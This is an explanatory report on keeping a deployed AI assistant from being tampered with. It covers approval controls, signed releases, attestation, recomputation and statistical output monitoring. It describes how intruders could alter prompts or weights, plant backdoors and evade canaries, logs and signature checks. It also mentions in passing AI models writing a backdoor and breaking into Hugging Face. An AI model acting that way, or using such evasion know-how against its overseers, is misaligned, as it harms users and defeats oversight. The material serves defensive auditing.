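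Small teams may not have a second person free to approve changes. The consultancy Stelligent (2018) argued that separation of duties does not need separate teams, or even several people, if there are enough tests, checks and logs for others to monitor the changes. This argument is reasonable for accidental errors but weaker for a stolen account, because colleagues may read the log only after users have read a false answer.

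Two administrators can approve each other's changes, with a trained manager filling in when one is on holiday. Someone who runs an assistant alone could have the system hold each change for 24 hours and email a director, who can cancel it. This is weaker than approval, since the change goes ahead if the director doesn't read the email, but an intruder could no longer change the assistant immediately and without the system alerting anyone.

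### What AI developers say they do

The leading developers have published some of their controls on insiders, mostly to explain how they prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic was already introducing two-party controls in 2023, according to its *Frontier Model Security*. Under the controls described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also requires signed changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, with extra reviews for some changes. It uses its model Claude to help review routine changes.

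The 2025 security standard put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, defining them as people who have, or can temporarily request, access to systems that process the weights. Those are the insiders best placed to tamper with a model. The two-party control should still make tampering harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop them. Anthropic's list of policy changes dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them, but gave no number.

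Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it now recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap said its security work should prevent the sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft. The company aims to have central records of all its critical development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". That would help catch tampering, but it does not require a second person to approve a change.

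OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for the weights of unreleased models. It also describes screening and training staff and monitoring for unusual internal activity. The list, which OpenAI calls non-exhaustive, does not mention approval of changes to a live system prompt. An earlier account, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, does describe multi-party approval of infrastructure changes, along with time-limited access for researchers, but it covers research systems rather than the live product.

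In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold all the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that the wider security work brought "great cost and delays" to research. Staff had complained about tighter access before. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes one person on OpenAI's internal restrictions, "you either had everything or nothing", but the same person added that access later matched people's needs better.

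Outsiders can check few of these statements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on a test of whether its security commitments had measurable thresholds. The developer had promised "strong access controls" without saying how to measure their strength. A customer can ask a supplier which changes to the live prompt, filter, routing and weights the system rejects without a second person's approval, who can override that requirement, and how often anyone did so in the past year.

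## Checking that the running system is the approved one

An enforced approval process controls which prompts, filters and model files should reach the live system, but it can't prove that the system is running them. A Northmoor platform engineer with full rights could replace the program that checks signatures. An operator can check the live system by verifying signatures on its files, having the hardware report which software it started, or rerunning a sample of requests on a separate machine.

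### Signed files

Northmoor's signing service already signs the hash of each approved prompt. The same method works for a whole release. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, has a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one OMS signature covers a list of related files instead of each file separately. At Northmoor it would work like this:

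1. After approval, the signing service computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, adapter, chat template, system prompt, filter settings and routing rules.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest, and signs the manifest with its private key.
3. Before loading anything, the server uses the matching public key to check the signature, and checks that the signer is one it has instructions to trust.
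4. The server hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any file is different, missing or extra, it refuses to start.

If the check passes, the files on the disk at that moment are the ones the key holder signed. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper about backdoors in a model's memory components, includes a working checker of this kind. The checker accepted the original model, rejected the altered one, and identified the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed.

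A signature protects only the files in the manifest. Developers often sign the weights but leave out templates and settings, which they expect to edit later. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through those unsigned files and fails if the signature covers the whole release. Signing plain-text instructions is no harder than signing weights. NVIDIA already uses OMS to sign "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that AI agents follow, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

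The signed weights also have to be the ones that run. Many organisations run a compressed copy of a model, often made by a third party, that stores each weight with fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular sources of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how it made its files for an outsider to rebuild one exactly from the original model and compare it with the published file. For four of the sources, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details and rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit.

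When an exact rebuild isn't possible, a statistical comparison is a poor substitute. In Liu and Tsai's tests, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights and the changes would look like harmless differences between compilers. The backdoor that GPT-6 Astra wrote into a news classifier changed a tenth as many weights. Northmoor can avoid the problem by doing its own compression and signing the compressed file it tested.

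### Who signs and who checks

More organisations sign models than check the signatures. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. But according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, customers must check a signature separately, by downloading the model, the signature and a certificate and then running a command. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which catches damaged downloads but may miss tampering by an intruder who can also change the list of checksums.

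*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes a similar gap in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes clusters. A cluster can check a program's signature before starting it, but in the usual setup KServe downloads the model's weights after that check, so nothing verifies them. Kliukovkin has proposed adding a check to the component that downloads the weights, and the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared. Hashing the weights during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

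### Changes after loading, and stolen keys

A signature check verifies the model files only at the moment it runs. Kliukovkin notes that another program sharing the same storage, or a person with permission to run commands there, could alter the files just after the check. If only the model server restarts, it reads the files again without a new check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that an attacker could also change the weights as they move from the main processor (CPU), which normally does the hashing, to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. It proposes hashing the weights on the GPU itself.

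Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the server doesn't need to read the files again, so an intruder can edit the weights in memory without invalidating any signature. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a chip design that would catch this by verifying small keyed checks, hidden inside the compressed weights, each time it reads them. On a small model, this slowed weight reading by 0.41%. Northmoor can't add circuits to chips it rents, but it can restart its servers every night and reload the weights from signed files. An intruder would then have to repeat a memory-only change every day, which would give Northmoor more chances to notice it.

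Someone who steals the signing key can sign an altered prompt, and every server will accept it. CoSAI describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging standard, although OMS also supports long-lived keys. CoSAI warns that long-lived keys can leak and cites the 2020 SolarWinds attack as an example. But the SolarWinds attackers altered the software during the build, and the company then signed it as usual. Short-lived certificates would not have stopped them, so the build system needs as much protection as the key.

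A signer can log in, receive a certificate that is valid for only minutes, and sign. The signature goes into a log that nobody can edit undetected. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype of this on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. A thief would need the signer's login instead of a stored key, and signing with it would leave an entry in the log. The entry helps only if somebody compares the log with the list of approved releases.

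A cluster administrator can switch the check off without the key. Kliukovkin's proposal explicitly assumes that nobody hostile controls the cluster's settings. An operator that wants protection from its own administrators needs evidence they can't fake, which attestation is meant to provide.

### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded. It normally comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this environment lets one company run the chip and another secure it. For example, Northmoor could rent a machine from Google and rely on Intel or AMD to stop Google's staff from interfering with it.

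Attestation on a rented GPU server works roughly as follows:

1. The processor creates an isolated virtual machine and encrypts its memory.
2. The processor hashes the first software that the virtual machine loads. Each piece of software then hashes the next one before starting it. Together these hashes form the measurement.
3. Northmoor's key server, which runs elsewhere, sends a new random number. The processor puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that is unique to the chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
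4. The GPU signs a similar report about its own firmware and settings. NVIDIA calls this mode confidential computing and first offered it on the H100.
5. The key server checks that both signatures come from genuine chips and compares the reports with the approved values. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights. If they don't, the server has only an encrypted file that it can't use.

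In some systems the user's own device makes the comparison and refuses to send a question if the values differ.

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine chip started the approved software. It doesn't cover the weights or the system prompt unless that software checks them, so attestation works best with signed files. If Northmoor's platform engineer replaces the program that checks signatures, the measurement changes and the server never gets its key.

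The measurement also describes the software only as it was at startup. It stays the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the approved software, or if an administrator edits a prompt through the software's own settings page. The approved version should therefore have no remote login and accept only signed settings.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) argues that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it ties customers to particular GPUs. These objections matter less to an operator worried about its own administrator accounts being hijacked, because chip makers are a different and probably smaller risk.

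### Published designs and public logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers have no remote login or general debugging tools, so an Apple engineer can't open a session on one and change it. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. The log is append-only, so Apple can't remove or rewrite entries without outsiders being able to tell. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it.

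The log stops Apple, or an intruder in Apple's release system, from secretly giving one user a different version, because that user's phone would reject software that isn't in the log. They could still approve bad software, but it would have to be in the log, which gives researchers a chance to find the change. The researchers might be looking for a few lines in a very large program, though, and up to 90 days late. Northmoor could get much of the same benefit without publishing anything by having its auditor keep the log.

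Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Google's models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses attestation to connect phones to protected servers. Apple and Google both design the AI chips they run, so their users don't get the separation between companies that Schneier describes.

Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, and not all of them have a confidential mode. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a research design that could work without one. A program in an isolated virtual machine, kept small so that it is easier to inspect, would decrypt the data and pass it to the AI chip. Anthropic presented the design as research, so its publication doesn't show that customers' requests already run this way.

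All three designs were mainly meant to keep data private. They also make tampering harder, because an administrator who can't log in to a server to read its data can't log in to change its answers either.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the encrypted memory that attestation relies on. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* presents the attack as a test of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA's promises about their server hardware. According to Schneier, the attack uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. A hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

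The device works because these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time. The researchers could watch the encrypted traffic and work out which pattern stood for which data. They extracted attestation keys from Intel servers whose security status was fully up to date. With such a key, they could run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

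The chip makers did not offer a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protections don't cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. AMD also declined to fix the physical attack described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which could let someone alter protected data as well as read it. However, AMD has fixed at least one flaw that required physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the updates from December 2025. That flaw was in firmware, which is probably much easier to change than the way a processor encrypts memory.

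An intruder with a stolen login can't plug a device into a server in a data centre, but they could buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and use it to sign false reports about other machines. A key server that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip would accept these too. Northmoor's key server should accept reports only from the specific chips that its cloud company confirms are in its data centres, if the company will provide that information.

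An attack called Fabricked is more worrying here because it needs only software, not physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it exploits the way AMD's server processors set up their internal connections during startup. A malicious cloud host can then read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests and didn't require running any code inside the victim's machine. Someone who hijacked the right administrator account at a cloud company might be able to carry it out. Attestation reports include the version of the chip's firmware, so a key server can at least reject machines that lack the latest security updates.

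### Recomputation

An operator can also check the answers themselves by rerunning some requests. Northmoor holds its model's weights, so it could do this in four steps:

1. The gateway picks real requests at random and records the user's question, the answer and the seed, a number that determines the server's random choices.
2. A separate machine, with different administrators, rebuilds the model's full input from approved copies of the prompt, template and policy documents.
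3. The machine runs the approved model over the input and the finished answer together, and calculates which token the model would have picked at each position.
4. It compares those tokens with the ones that the user received and raises an alert if the difference is too large.

The separate machine must not copy the full input from the live server's records. If an intruder has added a false sentence to the live prompt, a rerun with that prompt would give the same false answer and the check would pass. The live server shouldn't choose the sample either, because an intruder could make it leave out the altered answers.

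Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual speed-up at three to five times.

### Why identical models can disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 100 each time. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

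These differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the answers may diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable token. Running the model over the finished answer avoids this problem because every position starts from the same earlier text.

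DiFR measures what remains. Many servers pick a token by giving each one a score and adding random noise that the seed determines:

z = ℓ + T·g

Here ℓ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and g is the noise. The server picks the token with the highest z. The checking machine uses the same seed, so it generates the same noise. It subtracts the z of the token the user received from the highest z it calculated. The result is zero if both machines picked the same token, small if rounding changed a close choice, and large if the approved model would hardly ever have picked that token.

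### Error rates

In the DiFR experiments, honest machines agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested their method at a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of honest batches. With about 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the full version. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When one of the three models ran on a mixture of GPU types, the standard score could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It could detect the rise when the checking machine used the same hardware and software as the server, so an operator should match them if possible.

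*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which compares the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. The server saves a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Between unaltered runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size. When the researchers altered the system prompt, at least 67 did. They set the limit at 38 differing values and had no false alarms or missed changes in their tests.

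The changes to those prompts were obvious. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, and another told it always to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues warn that minor edits are much harder to detect, and *TensorCommitments* (2026) later found that TOPLOC missed small edits to weights, as well as prompts with a swapped name or adjective. An intruder who wants to mislead policyholders is more likely to make a small change, such as swapping a phone number, than an obvious one, so TOPLOC's perfect score is a poor guide to how well it would catch real tampering.

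TOPLOC also can't show that the model wrote the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest server could write any text, run the approved model over it and save a valid record. DiFR should do better because the approved model would rarely have picked the false words. An average over thousands of tokens could still hide a single false phone number, so the operator should also look for individual tokens with very large differences.

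Other papers check parts of the calculation inside trusted hardware. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a protected processor to check one stage of the GPU's work. The check caught every error the researchers introduced and raised no false alarms. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested two published methods of planting backdoors in weights. When it recomputed the altered parts of the model, the results differed by several orders of magnitude more than rounding could explain. Small edits are therefore detectable if the checker recomputes the right part of the model, but may be invisible in the last layer.

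### How many requests to check

In the earlier example, an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, ten of them on a topic where an intruder has altered its answers. If the operator rechecks 1% of requests, the chance of catching at least one of the altered answers is 9.6% on the first day and 95% within 30 days. If it rechecks 10%, the chance is 65% on the first day. The extra computing would be roughly 2–3% of what the assistant already uses. The sample changes every day, unlike a fixed list of test questions, so the chance of having caught an altered answer keeps rising.

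This calculation assumes that the check can detect a single altered answer, but the DiFR results are for changes that affect the whole batch. Rechecking 1,000 answers a day in batches of 20 also means running 50 tests a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce a false alert every two days on average. Staff will soon ignore alerts that frequent, so the system should automatically test a second sample before it contacts anyone.

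Recomputation also creates another copy of users' questions, which the operator has to protect, and it requires the weights, the full input and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* notes that customers of a closed model never have all of these. The Government Digital Service can verify its own prompt and filters but can't recompute Claude's answers. Sending the questions to Amazon again would only compare the provider's system with itself.

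In principle, a provider could prove mathematically to customers that it ran the right model, without revealing the weights. Ong and colleagues calculated that one such method from 2024 would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model. Newer methods may be much faster, but according to *FlashProve-Next*, full proofs of this kind still cover a simplified version of the model rather than the one that runs.

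### Which changes each check covers

Northmoor should start with signed files, because they cover the most change points and need no new hardware. Recomputation can follow, since it works even if an intruder has disabled the signature check. Attestation may have to wait until Northmoor next changes its servers.

| Change point | Signed files | Attestation | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, if the manifest includes it | Only if the attested software checks the signature | Yes, but may miss small edits |
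| Sampling settings | Yes, if the manifest includes them | Only if the attested software checks the signature | Yes, but small changes need thousands of tokens |
| Chat template | Yes, if the manifest includes it | Only if the attested software checks the signature | Yes, if a sampled question contains the trigger |
| Output filter | Yes, for its settings | Only if the filter runs on an attested machine | Only if the checking machine also runs the filter |
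| Retrieval store | Only if the operator signs each document | No, unless the attested software checks each document | Only if the checking machine searches an approved copy |
| Gateway routing | Yes, for the routing rules | Yes, if the user's device checks the server that answers | Yes, if the sample includes a redirected request |
| Adapter | Yes, at loading | Only if the attested software checks the signature | Usually, but may miss small edits |
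| Full weights | Yes, at loading | Only if the attested software checks the signature | Usually, but may miss small edits or an unused trigger |
| Inference server code | Yes, at startup | Yes, at startup | Yes, if the sample includes an altered answer |

All three checks will pass a malicious change that went through the approval process. Suppose an intruder controls the accounts of two of Northmoor's prompt editors, and uses one to propose a false sentence about storm damage and the other to approve it. The signing service signs the new prompt and the server accepts the signature. The attestation report is correct, because the software hasn't changed. The checking machine loads the same approved prompt and reproduces the same false answer. The checks would also pass a model that already had a backdoor when its publisher signed it. To find such a change, somebody has to test whether the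 answers are true. The signature still records whose accounts approved the sentence and when, so investigators would know which two logins to examine first.

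## Detecting altered answers and restoring the system

An intruder who uses two stolen accounts to get a false sentence approved still leaves traces in the log of who changed what and in the answers users receive. Operators can monitor both, and after an attack they can use them to work out which answers were wrong.

### Logs that an administrator cannot erase

Northmoor's control-plane log should cover every change point in its inventory. When somebody changes a prompt, filter, sampling setting, routing rule, document, adapter, model file or server program, the entry should include:

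- the time
- the account, and the key or session it used
- the network address
- the hashes of the old and new versions
- the number of the approval

The log should also record new administrators, permissions and keys. It should include failed attempts too, because someone who has just taken over an account often tries things the account isn't allowed to do.

A separate log of answers should record short hashes of the prompt, filter, adapter and weights that produced each answer. The four hashes take up almost no space, and after an incident investigators can use them to identify the answers that came from an altered component.

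Intruders may wait months before using a login. LiteLLM's master key was public for 136 days before an attacker used it. By then, an operator that kept only 90 days of logs could not have checked whether anyone had tried such a key in the first six weeks. A year is a reasonable minimum for keeping control-plane logs. Control-plane events are few and contain little about users, so keeping them costs less and raises fewer privacy problems than keeping conversations.

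Some cloud permissions let their holder redirect or delete logs, so Northmoor shouldn't keep its only copy in the account that runs the assistant. It can send each log entry within seconds to a separate cloud account with different administrators. Write-once storage in that account prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting an entry before a set date.

Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Updating the hash in entry 501 then breaks the match with entry 502, and so on up to the latest entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so Northmoor should send the latest hash to its auditor each day.

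These measures protect only the entries that arrive. An intruder with full rights on a server can stop the program that sends them or make it send false ones. If the program also sends a routine entry every minute, a gap of several minutes can set off an alarm. The cloud company's record of the same changes is a useful second source, because an intruder who controls only the server can't edit it.

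Only a few events should wake anyone.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A live prompt, filter, routing rule or model file changes without a matching approval | Wake the on-call engineer |
| A server rejects a file because its signature is wrong | Wake the on-call engineer |
| Log entries stop arriving, or someone changes where they go | Wake the on-call engineer |
| Someone gains administrator rights or resets an administrator's login at night | Wake the on-call engineer |
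| Someone uses emergency access | Call a second person |
| An administrator logs in from a new device | Message the account's owner and check the same day |
| Someone copies a large number of conversations | Check the same day |
| An approved change goes live | Tell everyone who can approve changes |

The first alert should produce few false alarms. Northmoor changes its prompt about five times a week, always with an approval number, so a change without one is either an emergency or tampering.

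The last alert is meant to catch an intruder who has taken over two editors' accounts. The real editors would get a message about an approval they never gave, and either of them could report it. The message should go by text or to a shared screen, since the intruder may also control the editors' email.

### Canary prompts

A canary prompt is a fixed test question that an operator sends regularly to a live system to see whether its answers have changed. The most useful ones have short answers that would cause harm if wrong. Northmoor could ask for its claims phone number, the deadline for reporting storm damage and whether its standard policy covers fences. A program checks each reply for the exact phone number, deadline or coverage answer, so a harmless change of wording doesn't set off an alarm.

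The questions should go through the public website, as a policyholder's would. A question sent straight to the inference server would not reveal tampering in the gateway, retrieval store or output filter.

With 30 canary prompts an hour, Northmoor would probably notice a false phone number within the hour if the change reached everyone. But the prompts cover only 30 facts, and an intruder can alter a different one. To find a change nobody predicted, the operator has to look for an overall shift in the answers. That requires statistics, because an unaltered model's answers also vary in wording from one run to the next.

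### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to test whether two sets of answers come from the same model. One set comes from a trusted reference, such as the approved model on a separate machine or the same service a month earlier. The other comes from the live system. The test works like this:

1. The operator chooses about 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from both systems.
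2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. It averages these counts for pairs within the reference set, pairs within the live set, and mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and repeats the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference.

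Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match at 10. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. In simulations with 50-token answers, the median power was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, a test that used only Wikipedia passages detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the training data. A test may therefore detect an intruder's retraining even if the test prompts cover a different subject.

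In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Some differed as much as if the provider had swapped in another model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints passed, and the paper discloses this.)

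A provider may cause these differences by compressing a model to save money or setting it up incorrectly, so they are not evidence of tampering. A failed test still gives an operator reason to check the control-plane log. A pass is also only weak evidence that the model is unaltered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, used the same test and warns that it covers only the samples evaluated.

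### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities that the server reports for the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of extra training. Adapters were much harder to detect than full retraining because they changed the weights less. The paper estimates that running the test every hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 a year, compared with about $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

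The researchers ran this test on 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, so the causes remain unknown.

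Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large model gateway, return token probabilities. Northmoor runs its own server and can record them, but many customers of closed models see only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar information from text alone, using "border inputs", prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a very low temperature, the server picks each about half the time. Suppose a small change to the model moves the odds at a temperature of 1 from 1:1 to 1.05:1. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds become 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131:1, so the server picks the same token almost every time.

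Sending five such prompts three times each was enough for a check. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to a larger one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for an average endpoint in the study. The method won't work everywhere, since the researchers found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

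Both tests react to almost any change, including routine software updates, so Northmoor would need a new baseline after each approved release. It should send the test questions with the live system prompt, or the test won't detect edits to that prompt. Neither test would detect a chat template altered to change answers only when a trigger phrase appears.

Some other tests are very accurate but would be a poor choice for detecting tampering. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 model substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms on 16 unaltered endpoints. But it is meant to catch resellers who swap models, and its designers wanted it to tolerate changes to the system prompt. If an intruder rewrote Northmoor's prompt, the assistant would probably still pass the test.

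### Changes that affect only some requests

An intruder who redirects one request in ten leaves the other nine unchanged, which makes the average difference much smaller. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, mixed answers from substitute models with genuine ones to see how small a share they could detect. Their test runs each live answer through the approved model and measures how surprising it is:

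z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's predicted probabilities at that point. The test first adjusts a single temperature for the whole batch, which removes most differences that affect every answer alike. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

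With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting when 10% of answers came from a substituted model, in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. The highest false alarm rate on any of 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. In one setting, it detected this at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older version. The result most relevant to tampering is that the test flagged a provider's added system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

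In the main comparison, older tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected a 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues set these tests to tolerate every temperature, penalty and default prompt that an honest provider might use, because an outside auditor doesn't know the provider's settings. Northmoor knows its own settings, so it can use a stricter threshold and should get better results from the older tests.

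If 1% of answers are altered, these tests probably can't detect it with 200 requests. On average only two of the answers would be altered, and the alarm in *API-TAIL* went off only when at least six were unusual.

An intruder who controls the gateway could also try to recognise Northmoor's canary prompts and send them to the approved model, while sending everyone else's questions to an altered one. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid recognisable patterns by sending ordinary questions once each. It ranks each live answer among several from the approved model. If the live model is the approved one, every rank is equally likely. Northmoor should similarly take its test questions from past conversations, with personal details removed, and change them often. It should send them from accounts that look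 like policyholders' accounts and keep the list of questions on a system that the assistant's administrators can't read.

### How many tests are enough

If a change affects a share p of requests, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that number has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The value of n is 299 for a change that affects 1% of requests and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, running 299 tests a day means one about every five minutes and adds 3% to the traffic. Running 2,995 a day means one every 29 seconds and adds about 30%.

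The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The tests are a random sample of the questions that real users ask, including who asks them.
- Each test has the same chance of meeting the change, whatever happened to the others.
- The intruder doesn't alter the affected share during the tests.
- The operator recognises an altered answer when it gets one.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If the operator recognises only half of the altered answers, it needs 598 tests instead of 299. If 1% of unaltered answers look suspicious, 299 tests will also produce about three false alarms, the same as the expected number of altered answers. Somebody has to check each suspicious answer, for example by rerunning the question on the approved copy.

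Tests may also not be independent. In Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Under those conditions, asking 299 questions in one conversation would reveal little more than asking one, so each test should start a new conversation.

A change aimed at one customer violates the first assumption completely, because tests from the operator's own accounts never trigger it. If an intruder makes the assistant give false bank details only to one building firm that Northmoor insures, increasing the number of these tests from 299 to 299,000 would not help detect the change.

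Northmoor has a better chance if it rechecks answers that customers have actually received. If the firm asks five questions a day and Northmoor rechecks a random 1% of all answers, the chance of rechecking at least one of the firm's answers is 4.9% each day and 95% over 60 days. Northmoor could instead recheck one answer a week for each business customer, including the firm, although the sampled answer might not mention bank details. No affordable sample is likely to help individual policyholders, who may ask one question a year.

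### Three faults at Anthropic

The routing fault was one of three accidental faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. These faults are the best public evidence of how long altered answers can go unnoticed.

| Fault | Began | Who was affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 4 September |
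| Stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| The server sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault lasted 30 days. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at only 0.18%, but the fix had not fully reached Bedrock when Anthropic published its account. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

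On the first day, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, so 299 random tests would have had a 91% chance of including at least one such request. The tests might still have revealed nothing, because the answers were worse on average but not obviously wrong. Anthropic ran evaluations during this period and says they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

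Better use of the control-plane log might have shortened the search. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a routine load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Marking every change on a chart of complaints would make such a coincidence easier to see. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters.

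Comparing files would not have found these faults, because the servers were running code and settings that Anthropic had released. The case is therefore better evidence about testing answers than about tampering in general.

### The response, in order

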